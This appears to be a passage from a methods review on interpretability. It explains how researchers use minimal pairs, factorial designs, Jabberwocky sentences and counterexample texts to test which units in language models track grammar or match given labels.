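*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, ACL 2026) scored units this way on all 67 BLiMP sets in seven models. It adapted the method from *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues), which had borrowed it from brain imaging and compared sentences with lists of non-words to find units for language in general. The 2026 study treated each entry of the activation vector after each layer as a unit, took its absolute value at the last token, and computed an unpaired t-statistic for it. It kept the top 1% of units, which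 in Gemma 3 4B is 870 out of 87,040 (34 layers with 2,560 entries each).

Some of these choices could miss relevant units. A unit with an activation of 1 on every grammatical sentence and −1 on every ungrammatical one would separate them perfectly but score zero, because its absolute values would be the same. A unit that responds more strongly to errors than to correct sentences would have a negative t-statistic and also rank low. The number of units may also include one signal several times, because each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the same entry often has similar values in neighbouring layers.

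### Why selection and testing need different sentences

If none of Gemma's 87,040 units responded to agreement, their t-statistics would still vary, because the sentences differ in other ways and some units would by chance respond more strongly to the grammatical ones. The top 1% (870 units) would have an average t-statistic of about 2.7 on the sentences used to select them, but about zero on new sentences. A researcher who reported only the first figure would wrongly conclude that these units respond to agreement.

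Kryvosheieva and colleagues split each set into two halves of 500 pairs each and selected units from each half separately. Depending on the set, 63% to 95% of the selected units were the same for both halves, compared with 1% by chance. The selection is therefore stable across sentences from the same template.

This doesn't show that the units respond to grammar. As a control, the researchers took only grammatical sentences, randomly relabelled half of them as ungrammatical, and repeated the selection. The overlap fell to 1.03%, so the units weren't ones that have extreme activations on all text. The control can't rule out effects of the templates, although the researchers also use it for that, for the same reason that shuffled labels can't rule out word frequency. In some BLiMP sets, the ungrammatical sentence contains *ever* where the grammatical one has another adverb, as in *The truck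 has ever tipped over*. A unit that responded to the adverb rather than to the error could be selected in both halves.

Sentences from a different source are a better test. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared their units with those selected using SyntaxGym and two other collections, one of which uses sentences from Wikipedia. About 5% to 18% of the units were the same, which is well above chance but far below the overlap within a template. Some of the drop is expected, since the collections don't test exactly the same constructions and one has only 40 pairs.

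### Do different kinds of agreement share units?

English has several kinds of agreement. A verb agrees with its subject, a determiner with its noun (*that chair*), and a reflexive pronoun with the word it refers to (*Many girls insulted themselves*). Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the top 1% of units for each of the BLiMP sets that test these kinds of agreement, to see how many units the sets shared.

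| Kind of agreement | Shared with other sets of the same kind | Shared with other kinds of agreement | Shared with other grammatical contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject–verb | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Reflexive pronoun | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

They conclude that agreement is a real category inside the models. Most other groupings that linguists use did not show up this clearly. For example, the four sets on quantifiers shared 2.1% of their units with one another and 3.0% with other sets.

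A further control makes the conclusion less secure. The researchers replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, changing the meaning but keeping the grammar correct. The units selected using these swaps overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. This is lower than the overlap between kinds of agreement, as the researchers point out, but only two points lower for reflexives. It is also higher than the overlap between agreement and other grammatical errors. Many of the shared units may therefore respond to an unexpected word, whether or not it breaks a rule. The swaps were only loosely matched for frequency, since the new word could be ten times rarer than the old one.

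To test whether the models use these units, the researchers selected them using half of each set, fixed their activations at zero, and tested the model on the other half. The share of pairs that the models passed fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop for the selected units ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma. Most of the contrast with random units disappeared when the researchers used an average activation instead of zero, with drops of 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones. When they set the top 5% of units to zero, the drop was 15.2 points, compared with 12.7 for random units.

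The selected units seem to matter somewhat more than others, at least in some models. But each test removed the units for one set and measured performance only on that set. None removed the units for subject–verb agreement to see whether performance on determiner–noun agreement also fell, which would test more directly whether the two share units. A more precise method exchanges activations between the two sentences of a pair, as the CausalGym benchmark does.

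*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) uses the same unpaired test on BLiMP to find "grammar neurons" in bilingual models, and keeps the top 5% in each part of the network. It measures neurons inside the MLP blocks, so the weak result for 5% of Kryvosheieva's units may not apply. That result is still a reason to compare any such selection with random neurons.

### Other ways of using paired activations

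*Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs*, a 2025 study of Qwen3, analyzes the two sentences in each pair together. It records each neuron's last-token activation on both and computes a correlation-based score for how reliably the activation distinguishes them. Besides BLiMP, it uses pairs in which the same statement is true of one concept and false of another, such as *A whisk adds air to a mixture* and *A cup adds air to a mixture*. The average neuron score per layer peaked in early layers for syntax and word endings, and in middle to late layers for meaning.

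Kryvosheieva and colleagues instead found the units for subject–verb and determiner–noun agreement mostly in the last layers, and few syntactic units of any kind in the middle, when they looked separately at the outputs of attention heads and MLP blocks. These results need not conflict, because the studies used different models, and a layer can have a high average from many neurons responding slightly yet contain few of the model's strongest units. But it is too early to say where in a language model grammar is located.

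Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, compared whole activation vectors in 104 models. For each of 150,000 pairs in English, Chinese and Russian, they subtracted the vector for the ungrammatical sentence from the vector for the grammatical one. They then used cosine similarity to find which other pairs produced the most similar difference. On average, the closest 1% of pairs in two models overlapped by 47% for English, 41% for Chinese and 14% for Russian. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower agreement for Chinese and Russian to less training text in those languages.

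Differences from the same BLiMP set were much more alike than differences from separate sets. This gap roughly halved with each step up to a broader linguistic category. That fits the finding that many BLiMP categories share few units.

Zhou and colleagues write that everything except the grammatical contrast cancels in the subtraction, although they acknowledge that some pairs may differ in more than one way. Two of their example pairs, *Anne hasn't respected herself/itself* and *Dana hasn't respected herself/itself*, have very similar differences. Both pairs replace *herself* with *itself*, so the differences would be similar even if the models represented only those two words and nothing about agreement. Such repeated swaps could explain part of the similarity within a set.

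### What a pair leaves uncontrolled

The subtraction removes what the two sentences share but leaves every difference between the words that were swapped. *Rose wasn't disturbing Mark* is grammatical and *Rose wasn't boasting Mark* is not, but *disturbing* and *boasting* also differ in meaning and frequency, and possibly in number of tokens. The sentences in a BLiMP pair have equal length only when counted in entries from BLiMP's own vocabulary, where *drop by* and *visit* each count as one. Agreement pairs are cleaner because they usually compare two forms of the same word.

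An ungrammatical sentence is usually less probable than its grammatical partner, so a unit that tracks how surprising a text is would score well on almost any BLiMP set. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu et al., 2026) gives evidence that models represent more than surprise. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish 50,000 sentences from books and news from versions damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probe did better than sentence probability on tests of grammar written by people, but worse on pairs in which both sentences were grammatical and one was implausible. Its scores correlated only weakly with probability.

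This result is about whole activation vectors and may not hold for a particular unit. Wang and colleagues also found that the signal is spread widely. Probes that used only about ten neurons still worked on BLiMP, even when the neurons were chosen at random, although well-chosen ones did better. A unit can therefore distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences without being specialised for grammar.

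Another problem is that a thousand pairs from one template are much less varied than a thousand sentences from a corpus. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP for its repetitive structures and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had noted that their program sometimes produced implausible sentences such as *Sam ran around some glaciers*, but argued that both sentences in such a pair are equally implausible. BLiMP's vocabulary is also repetitive. White and Arase found that 20 words, counting all forms of a word as one, make up 14.3% of its nouns, verbs and adjectives.

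### The same contrasts with rare words

White and Arase rebuilt all 67 BLiMP sets to find out how much the results depend on common words. For each set, they generated 1,000 pairs with nouns, verbs and adjectives in each of three frequency ranges: common (3.5 to 5.5 on the Zipf scale), rare (2.4 to 3.2) and very rare (1.2 to 2.2). One common-word pair is *Andrea isn't avoided by Irene* and *Andrea isn't responded by Irene*. A version of the same contrast with very rare words is *These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman*, with *lolled* replacing *lugged* in the ungrammatical sentence.

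The average log probability per word was 2.58 lower with the rarest words than with the most common ones, which makes each word about 13 times less likely. But the share of pairs that the seven base models passed fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points from common to very rare words. This is good evidence that the subtraction works as intended for sentence probability, because rare words lower the probability of both sentences in a pair and the effect mostly cancels.

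The average hides large changes in both directions.

| Contrast | Passed with common words | Passed with very rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Which verbs allow a passive (*lugged* / *lolled*) | 80.4% | 65.8% |
| Gender of a reflexive pronoun (*himself* / *itself*) | 97.4% | 90.1% |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 92.5% | 93.2% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 83.4% | 85.8% |
| Subject–verb agreement across a relative clause | 66.3% | 74.7% |

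The losses are largest where the right choice depends on information about a particular word. The model must encode that *loll* doesn't take an object to reject *lolled by the gasman*, and that an opa is a grandfather to choose *himself* after *opa*. Agreement depends much less on this kind of information, since the endings show which words are singular or plural.

Rare words may even help with agreement by removing misleading sequences. In *This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers*, the wrong verb would produce *sergeants have*, which is a plausible sequence. The very rare version would produce *zombis have*, which a model has probably seen far less often. So with common words, a difference in response to agreement errors can partly reflect familiar neighbouring words.

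Sentence probabilities also failed to reveal some drops in accuracy. Some verbs can omit their object and others can't, so *Shysters thieve* is acceptable and *Shysters chasten* is not. Accuracy on this contrast, measured by sentence probability, was less than three percentage points lower with very rare words than with common ones. When the researchers instead asked six of the models whether each sentence was acceptable, accuracy fell from 87.0% with common words to 72.6% with very rare ones.

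Rare words also split into more tokens. The grammatical sentences averaged 9.73 tokens with common words and 14.00 with very rare ones, although the number of words hardly changed. To control for this, White and Arase matched common-word and very-rare-word pairs from the same set on token length. Only 20.7% of the pairs matched exactly, and 33.6% matched to within one token. The average drop was 2.7 points for the exact matches and 2.4 for the looser ones, compared with 1.5 for all the pairs. Longer token sequences therefore don't explain the drop, but, as with lists of single-token words, the pairs that remain after such strict matching may be unusual.

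Some of the new pairs were also hard for people. Three native speakers judged a sample of 720 pairs. For the contrasts on which the models had done worse with rarer words, the speakers could not decide on 15.6% of the common-word pairs and 32.5% of the very rare ones, often because they didn't know a word. When the models were asked directly, their accuracy on the sampled pairs from those contrasts fell by 6.7 points from common to very rare words. The drop was 4.2 points when White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two speakers chose the intended sentence, so unclear pairs account for part of it. For a few contrasts there weren't enough suitable rare verbs or adjectives, so the program used more common ones.

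Choosing new common words had about as large an effect as making the words rare. The median model scored 1.6 points lower on the new common-word pairs than on the original BLiMP. In one set, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 46.8%. White and Arase had also changed the program and its vocabulary, but a drop of this size is a reason not to rely on one set of sentences from a template.

White and Arase measured probabilities rather than units, but their three frequency ranges could also help test a unit. If a unit selected using agreement pairs with common words shows the same difference on pairs with very rare words, familiar word sequences are a less likely explanation. The test suits agreement because models can still get agreement right with very rare words. It suits passives less well, since a unit that tracks which verbs allow a passive might stop responding because the model hasn't learned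 the verb.

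## Factorial designs and meaningless sentences

A minimal pair changes one property of a sentence, while a factorial design changes two or more and includes every combination of their values. Psychologists call this crossing the variables. Crossing helps separate properties that nearly always occur together. In *The keys are on the table*, the subject is also the last noun before the verb, so a unit that responds to the plural could be responding to the number of the subject or of the nearest noun. In *The key to the cabinet*, a second noun separates the subject from the verb that follows, and a writer can make either noun plural without changing the other.

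This gives four conditions. The table shows invented activations for three units, recorded at the next word, *probably*, so that the token is the same in all four.

| Start of the sentence | Subject | Nearer noun | Subject unit | Nearest-noun unit | Mismatch unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | singular | singular | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The key to the cabinets | singular | plural | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
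| The keys to the cabinet | plural | singular | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| The keys to the cabinets | plural | plural | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

A main effect is the effect of one variable averaged over the values of the other. For the subject unit:

main effect of subject number = (3.0 + 3.8)/2 − (1.0 + 1.4)/2 = 2.2

main effect of nearer noun = (1.4 + 3.8)/2 − (1.0 + 3.0)/2 = 0.6

interaction = (3.8 − 3.0) − (1.4 − 1.0) = 0.4

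The interaction measures how much the effect of one variable depends on the other. Here, making *cabinet* plural adds 0.8 after *keys* but only 0.4 after *key*. The unit mainly tracks the subject, but the nearer noun has a small influence.

The nearest-noun unit has a main effect of 0 for the subject and 2.0 for the nearer noun, with no interaction. A researcher who compared only the all-singular and all-plural sentences would see a difference of 2.0 and might mistake this unit for a subject unit. The mismatch unit, which responds when the two nouns differ in number, has two main effects of 0 and an interaction of −4.0. A minimal pair would be misleading here, because changing *key* to *keys* before *cabinet* raises the mismatch unit's response by 2.0, as much as it raises the subject unit's.

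Crossing the two variables makes them uncorrelated. If singular counts as −1 and plural as +1, the products of the two values in the four conditions are +1, −1, −1 and +1, which add up to zero, so the correlation is zero. In the linear model of confounding, sentences with plural subjects and sentences with singular subjects then have the same average C. Matching achieves this too, but it holds C constant, so the researcher learns nothing about the effect of C. A factorial design measures both effects from the same sentences. The conditions must stay the same size, though. If a filter removed 60 of the 100 sentences in the all-plural condition and none from the others, the correlation would be −0.21.

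The design controls only the variables that the researcher crosses. In all four conditions the subject is also the first noun, so the subject unit might just store the number of the first noun. Sentences that begin *Near the cabinets, the key* would test this, because their subject is the second noun.

A threshold can also produce an interaction. Suppose each plural noun adds 1 to a latent's input, and the latent's activation is that input minus 1, or zero if the result is negative. The four activations would be 0, 0, 0 and 1, which gives an interaction of 1 even though the nouns contribute to the input independently.

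### Number units in a recurrent network

The best-known use of this design on single units dates from before transformers became dominant, when many language models were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry a memory forward. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied a recurrent network with 1,300 units trained on Wikipedia. After a phrase such as *the boy near the cars*, the network should give *greets* a higher probability than *greet*. The researchers crossed the grammatical number of the two nouns, generated 600 sentences for each condition, and set each unit to zero in turn to see which ones the network's performance depended on.

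Only two units, 776 and 988, consistently reduced accuracy to around chance (50%) in the harder conditions. In the table, "little change" means a drop of less than 10 points.

| Subject / nearer noun | Whole network | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| singular / singular | 99.2% | little change | little change |
| singular / plural | 87.2% | 54.2% | little change |
| plural / singular | 92.0% | little change | 48.0% |
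| plural / plural | 99.0% | little change | 78.3% |

Unit 988 matters for singular subjects and unit 776 for plural ones, and both matter most when the nearer noun differs from the subject in number. If the researchers had used only sentences with two singular nouns, they would have found neither unit. On a test set taken from a corpus, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 made little difference, probably because the corpus mixed easy sentences with hard ones.

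Lakretz and colleagues also found ten units that behaved like the nearest-noun unit described above. While the network was reading the subject, a classifier could recover the subject's number from any one of them. Once a noun with the other number appeared, the classifier's answers reversed.

To find units that track sentence structure, the researchers counted how many phrases were still open at each word. This number tends to rise as a sentence goes on, so a unit that only counts words could be mistaken for one that tracks structure. They therefore sampled words evenly from every combination of position (7th to 12th) and depth (3 to 8 open phrases). One unit they found, 1150, stayed active from the subject to its verb, even across a relative clause. It had unusually strong connections to units 776 and 988, which would make those units keep what they had stored until the verb.

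This is good evidence that the network used some information about structure. It is weaker evidence that units 776 and 988 store the grammatical number of the subject rather than that of the first noun, because the subject was the first noun in every agreement task. The finding may not carry over to current models, because a transformer can access the subject through its attention heads and doesn't need to hold its number in a memory cell.

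### Counterbalancing

People are likely to read *The keys to the cabinet* differently if they have just read *The key to the cabinet*. Each human participant in an experiment should therefore see each item in only one condition, but see every condition equally often. Researchers arrange this with a Latin square, a grid in which each condition appears once in every row and once in every column. Here S and P stand for singular and plural, with the subject's number first.

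| Item | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | List 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| key / cabinet | SS | SP | PS | PP |
| boy / car | SP | PS | PP | SS |
| author / book | PS | PP | SS | SP |
| pilot / plane | PP | SS | SP | PS |

Each participant reads one list in random order, mixed with unrelated filler sentences that hide the pattern. Counterbalancing means arranging a design so that a nuisance variable, such as the choice of item, affects all conditions equally.

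An experiment on a model that keeps no memory between prompts doesn't need separate lists, fillers or a random order. The model can process all four versions of every item, which is better than a Latin square because differences between items cancel exactly.

Counterbalancing is still necessary inside a prompt. If the prompt contains several sentences or offers two answers, their order can affect the activations, so each order should occur equally often in each condition. Words should also appear in different grammatical roles. If *key* is always the subject, a unit that responds only to the word *keys* will appear to track plural subjects. Adding phrases like *the cabinet near the keys*, where *keys* is not the subject, would reveal the mistake. When a researcher selects units on half of the items and tests them on the other half, all four versions of an item should be in the same half.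 Otherwise the test sentences will be nearly the same as the selection sentences.

### Many crossed features at once

The number of conditions grows quickly. Eight variables with two values each give 256 combinations, and some of them may not make grammatical sentences. Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, estimate the effects of many features together. Their method, MLEM for short, predicts how far apart the activations for two sentences are from the list of features on which the sentences differ:

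squared distance ≈ w1·(differ in clause type) + w2·(differ in tense) + w3·(differ in subject type) + …

Each bracket is 1 if the sentences differ on that feature and 0 if they don't. A program finds the non-negative weights that best predict the distances over all pairs of sentences. For example, *He smiles* and *Who smiled?* differ in clause type and tense. If the weights for those features were 5 and 2, the predicted squared distance would be 7.

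The program measures a feature's importance by shuffling the feature's values in a way that preserves their relationship with the other features, then checking how much worse the predictions become. A feature that matters only because it correlates with another should score low. The researchers also generated their sentences from templates that vary the features separately. Strong correlations remained only in the largest of the four sentence sets, which combined the other three and added more constructions.

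At every layer of BERT, clause type (*He smiles* or *Who smiles?*) separated short sentences the most. Subject type (*He* or *The boy*) came next, then tense, which peaked at layer 5, and then person (*He* or *I*), which had a detectable effect only from layer 7. The order was the same in 25 copies of BERT trained from different random starts. In an untrained BERT, the importance of each feature hardly changed from layer to layer, so the rise and fall in the trained model doesn't come from the sentences alone.

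Jalouzot and colleagues also fitted the model to each entry of BERT's activation vectors separately. In layer 5, they found clusters of entries that each depended mainly on a single feature. By contrast, in work with top-activating sentences, entries in BERT's final layer looked no more meaningful than random directions. The difference in layers may explain some of this contrast. The stimuli could also contribute, because these sentences vary in only a few ways, and an entry that responds to twenty properties of English will look specialised if the stimuli vary just one of them.

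The version they tested has no interaction terms, although the method allows them. That version would describe the mismatch unit badly, because *The key to the cabinet* and *The keys to the cabinets* differ on both features but produce the same activation. Distances also don't show whether a feature raises or lowers a unit's activation.

*What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) uses MLEM to compare whole models by how much each feature matters at each layer. A related method in *Beyond Decodability* (2026) predicts the activations themselves from many features in one regression, then removes features to measure how much worse the prediction gets. Features of individual words explained more of the activations than syntactic features, but the syntactic features also made a unique contribution.

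### Structure without meaning

Researchers can also cross sentence structure with the meaning of the words. These examples are invented.

| | Real words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence order | The farmer watered the young trees | The blenter frotched the mip tands |
| Scrambled | trees the watered young farmer the | tands the frotched mip blenter the |

The sentence with invented words is an example of Jabberwocky, named after Lewis Carroll's poem. It keeps *the* and endings such as *-ed* and *-s*, so a reader can tell that some blenter did something to some tands. Another way to remove meaning is to combine real words into grammatical nonsense, as in Chomsky's *Colourless green ideas sleep furiously*.

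In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested probes meant to read sentence structure from activations. They trained the probes on normal English, then tested them on Jabberwocky sentences, made by replacing words with invented ones and leaving the structure unchanged. The share of grammatical links that one probe recovered fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. With BERT, that probe still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. A second probe did worse on GPT-2 than a rule that links each word to the next.

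So the probes had relied partly on meaning. A probe can use the meanings of "dog" and "bone" to predict which one does the eating. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax, because the probes may be at fault. Training the probes on Jabberwocky as well would help settle this, but the researchers didn't have enough invented words.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, ran the full two-by-two design on 16 models. They measured how closely pairs of models match in which texts they represent as similar, where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.38 for lists of real words, 0.34 for Jabberwocky and 0.31 for lists of invented words. Normal sentences scored highest, so their score must be at least about 0.48, which is the score for sentences with one invented word.

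This suggests that structure and word meaning interact. Removing structure causes a drop of at least 0.10 when the words are real, but only 0.03 when they are invented. Models seem to match on structure mainly when it combines meaningful words. However, the lists also lacked function words such as *the* and *to*, so some of the effect of structure may come from losing those words rather than word order.

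### Finding language-selective units

Neuroscientists use brain imaging to locate the language areas of a person's brain by contrasting sentences with lists of non-words, a method called a localiser. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave the same 240 sentences and 240 lists to language models, and selected the 1% of units whose activation was most reliably stronger for sentences. With these units set to zero, Mistral 7B continued *The quick brown fox* with *foxfool foolfoolfoolfool*, but it could still finish the sentence when random units were removed instead. Removing even the top 0.125% clearly lowered scores on grammar tests.

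The localiser contrast compares sentences with scrambled non-words, so it changes word meaning and structure at once. To separate the two, AlKhamissi and colleagues recorded the selected units' responses to new stimuli from all four conditions. The response pattern was similar to that of the human language areas, which respond most to sentences, less to scrambled words and Jabberwocky, and least to scrambled non-words. Random units showed a different pattern.

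As with minimal pairs, a unit that tracks predictability could produce the same result, since sentences are the most predictable of the four conditions and scrambled non-words the least. However, the selected units also responded less to computer code than to sentences, which counts against this explanation because code is often easy to predict.

Localisers for other abilities have been less successful. AlKhamissi and colleagues tried one that compares hard sums with easy ones and another that compares stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. They found specialised units for reasoning in three of ten models and for social inference in four. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 16 models in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. Removing the units that responded least sometimes did more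 damage than removing those that responded most. Units from the arithmetic contrast also often mattered more for social questions than units from the social contrast did. The social localiser has only ten stories of each kind, so the units it selects could easily be responding to something else in those stories.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, had more success with minimal pairs. For 46 tasks in six larger models, they estimated how much each neuron contributes to choosing the right answer over the answer to a slightly different problem. Tasks of the same broad kind shared 12.9% of their most important neurons, while tasks of different kinds shared 3.0%. Disabling the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks, but by less than 0.5 points on reasoning tasks.

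By contrast, AlKhamissi and colleagues report that a model without its language units can't do any task presented in words. The two results probably concern different neurons. Comparing sentences with non-words finds units that are active whenever a model reads normal text, and every task depends on them. Comparing a minimal pair, such as *the key is* and *the keys are*, finds neurons that help with one grammatical choice.

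### Script and word order in multilingual models

Similarly, a unit that is active on Hindi might respond to its grammar, its vocabulary or just its alphabet. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this by selecting neurons and sparse autoencoder latents that are active mainly in one language, then repeating the selection after either rewriting the text in Latin letters or shuffling its words.

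For languages with other scripts, the units selected using the rewritten text were mostly different from those selected using the original. The overlap (units in both sets divided by units in either) was typically below 0.3, and the overlap with the units for English was close to zero. Shuffling had much less effect. For Korean and languages in Cyrillic script, the overlap was often above 0.7. It was also high for Chinese, Japanese and Thai, but these languages don't put spaces between words, so how much a shuffle disrupts them depends on how the program divides up the text.

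The larger models could translate the rewritten text reasonably well, so they hadn't simply failed to understand it. In the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, switching off the neurons that Hindi shared with shuffled Hindi multiplied perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.79, while switching off the neurons selected only for Hindi in its normal order multiplied it by 1.08. For English, the figures were 1.12 and 0.96.

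The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. The selection picks units that distinguish one language from another, and the script alone is usually enough to tell Hindi from Chinese. It would miss units that track grammatical structure in many languages. The two changes also differ greatly in size, because shuffling keeps nearly all the tokens while a new script replaces them. Verma and colleagues didn't cross the two changes, so their results can't show whether word order matters more in one script than in another.

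### Are invented words a fair test?

The main objection to Jabberwocky also concerns tokens. A tokeniser splits *frotched* into fragments that the model has rarely or never seen together, so a weaker response may reflect the unusual fragments rather than the missing meaning. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tests models on invented languages and reports that text far from familiar token patterns is harder for every model tested than other text of the same length.

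The localiser may have this problem, because AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every stimulus to 12 tokens to match their lengths and recorded the last token. If a non-word takes two tokens on average, only six of the twelve non-words remain, and the last token may come from the middle of one. For a sentence, the last token is more likely to be a complete word. Some of the "language" units might therefore respond to the end of a word.

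A factorial design answers part of the objection. Jabberwocky and its scrambled version contain the same invented words, so a difference between them can't come from how those words split into tokens. The objection still applies to the effect of word meaning, which compares real words with invented ones, and to the interaction. There is some evidence that models can cope with unfamiliar words. A single invented word hardly changed how well models handled agreement in Wu and Khosla's study, and very rare words did little harm in the rebuilt BLiMP sets, but a sentence full of invented words is stranger than the sentences in either test.

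Nonsense sentences made from real words avoid invented tokens. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that shuffles content words of the same form, so that plural nouns replace plural nouns and past-tense verbs replace past-tense verbs. The output isn't always grammatical, because the program ignores whether a verb takes an object and can produce sentences like *The farmer slept the trees*. Individual words also keep their meanings, so a unit that responds to words about farming will still respond to them.

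Matching the number of tokens helps with Jabberwocky, but the word fragments are still unfamiliar. A researcher can measure the effect of splitting by breaking real words into the same number of pieces. If a unit responds to sentence order in both Jabberwocky and nonsense made of real words, neither unfamiliar fragments nor leftover word meanings can easily explain the response.

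## Writing new text to test an explanation

In the designs described so far, the researcher picks a variable and then looks for units that respond to it. Often the researcher instead starts with a unit and a proposed explanation of it, usually a label that a language model generated from the unit's top-activating examples.

The top examples usually have both the property in the label (T) and its confounds (C), while the random passages that graders compare them with usually have neither. To test the label, a researcher has to write text for the other two conditions of the 2×2 factorial design: near misses, which have the surface features of the top examples but don't fit the label (C without T), and reworded texts, which fit the label but lack those features (T without C).

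### A unit labelled "song titles"

A researcher might label a unit "song titles" because its top examples, like those of neuron 221 in BERT, are questions about the meaning of songs. The first step in testing this label is to decide what it covers, such as whether album titles count. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that even "years between 2000 and 2003" is unclear, since it may or may not include 2000 and 2003. If researchers settle such questions after seeing the activations, they can make almost any label appear to fit.

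The researcher then writes the texts, and someone who has seen only the label predicts whether each will produce a high or low activation. The researcher runs the model only after that person has made all the predictions. The activations below are invented.

| Text | Kind | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the song *Hurt* by Johnny Cash mean? | fits, usual wording | high | 6.1 |
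| The band closed with *Layla*. | fits, reworded | high | 0.7 |
| My grandmother hummed *Ring of Fire* while she cooked. | fits, reworded | high | 0.9 |
| What does the poem *Ozymandias* by Percy Shelley mean? | near miss | low | 5.6 |
| Where did Eric Clapton learn to play the guitar? | near miss | low | 0.8 |
| The acrobat jumped through a ring of fire. | near miss | low | 0.4 |
| The bus to the airport leaves at nine. | unrelated | low | 0.3 |

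Three of the seven predictions are wrong. The unit doesn't activate on song titles without the question, but it does activate on the question when no song is mentioned. If the researcher had used only the first and last texts, the label would have seemed correct. A real test needs dozens of texts of each kind, because a single text can fail for an unrelated reason, such as *Layla* also being a first name.

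The researcher might now change the label to "questions about what something means". The new label fits all seven texts, but the researcher chose it to fit them, so it needs to be tested on new texts.

### Text on which two explanations disagree

"Questions about a named work" also fits all seven texts. Writing more questions about the meaning of songs won't help a researcher choose between the two labels, since both lead to the same prediction. The useful texts are controversial stimuli, which are chosen because two candidate explanations lead to different predictions about them.

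| Text | "Questions about what something means" | "Questions about a named work" |
|---|---|---|
| What does the song *Hallelujah* mean? | high | high |
| What does the word *ubiquitous* mean? | high | low |
| Who painted *Guernica*? | low | high |

Suppose predictions from the correct label are right 90% of the time. A high activation on the *ubiquitous* question then has a probability of 0.9 under the first label and 0.1 under the second, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 0.9/0.1 = 9. A high activation on the *Hallelujah* question has a probability of 0.9 under both labels, so it leaves the odds unchanged. A low activation on *Guernica* would multiply the odds by another 9, for a combined factor of 81, provided the *ubiquitous* and *Guernica* results are independent. Results from ten versions of the same question with different words in place of *ubiquitous* would not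 be independent.

Both labels may also be wrong. If neither controversial question activates the unit, the unit may respond only when both properties are present, as in a question about the meaning of a work. If both questions activate it, it may respond to short factual questions in general.

When two candidate explanations are programs that each predict a number, researchers can search for the text on which the predictions differ most. As with gradient searches for activating text, the result may be so strange that neither explanation was meant to cover it, so the search should be limited to ordinary sentences.

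### Counterexamples in automated explanation

Researchers have used generated counterexamples almost since automated labelling began. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which studied GPT-2, the researchers also asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and to revise each label after seeing the neuron's activations on them. The paper reports that this raised the labels' scores, but warns that a high-scoring label may do very poorly on unfamiliar text because the label only describes a correlation.

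Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 out of 1. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put each into a sentence. On average, the neuron activated on 64% of them. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday. To find activations outside the label, the researchers collected text from a corpus that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the label. Only half of the text did. The researchers counted any activation above zero, so some of the activations outside the labels were probably weak ones that a label written from top examples isn't meant to cover.

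Among these neurons, a higher original score did not predict a better result on the new sentences (correlation −0.1). The original score came from ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to *2000* but has the label "2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains *2001*, the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%, so the score will almost never reveal the mistake. About half of the sentences a researcher writes to fit the label will contain *2001*.

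In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) applied near misses to sparse autoencoder latents. They replaced the random passages with sentences similar to those that activate the latent, which refuted labels more effectively and exposed biases in existing labelling methods. Labels tended to be too broad and to not account for latents with several triggers. They therefore split each label into components and refined it step by step, and report that both changes improved the labels.

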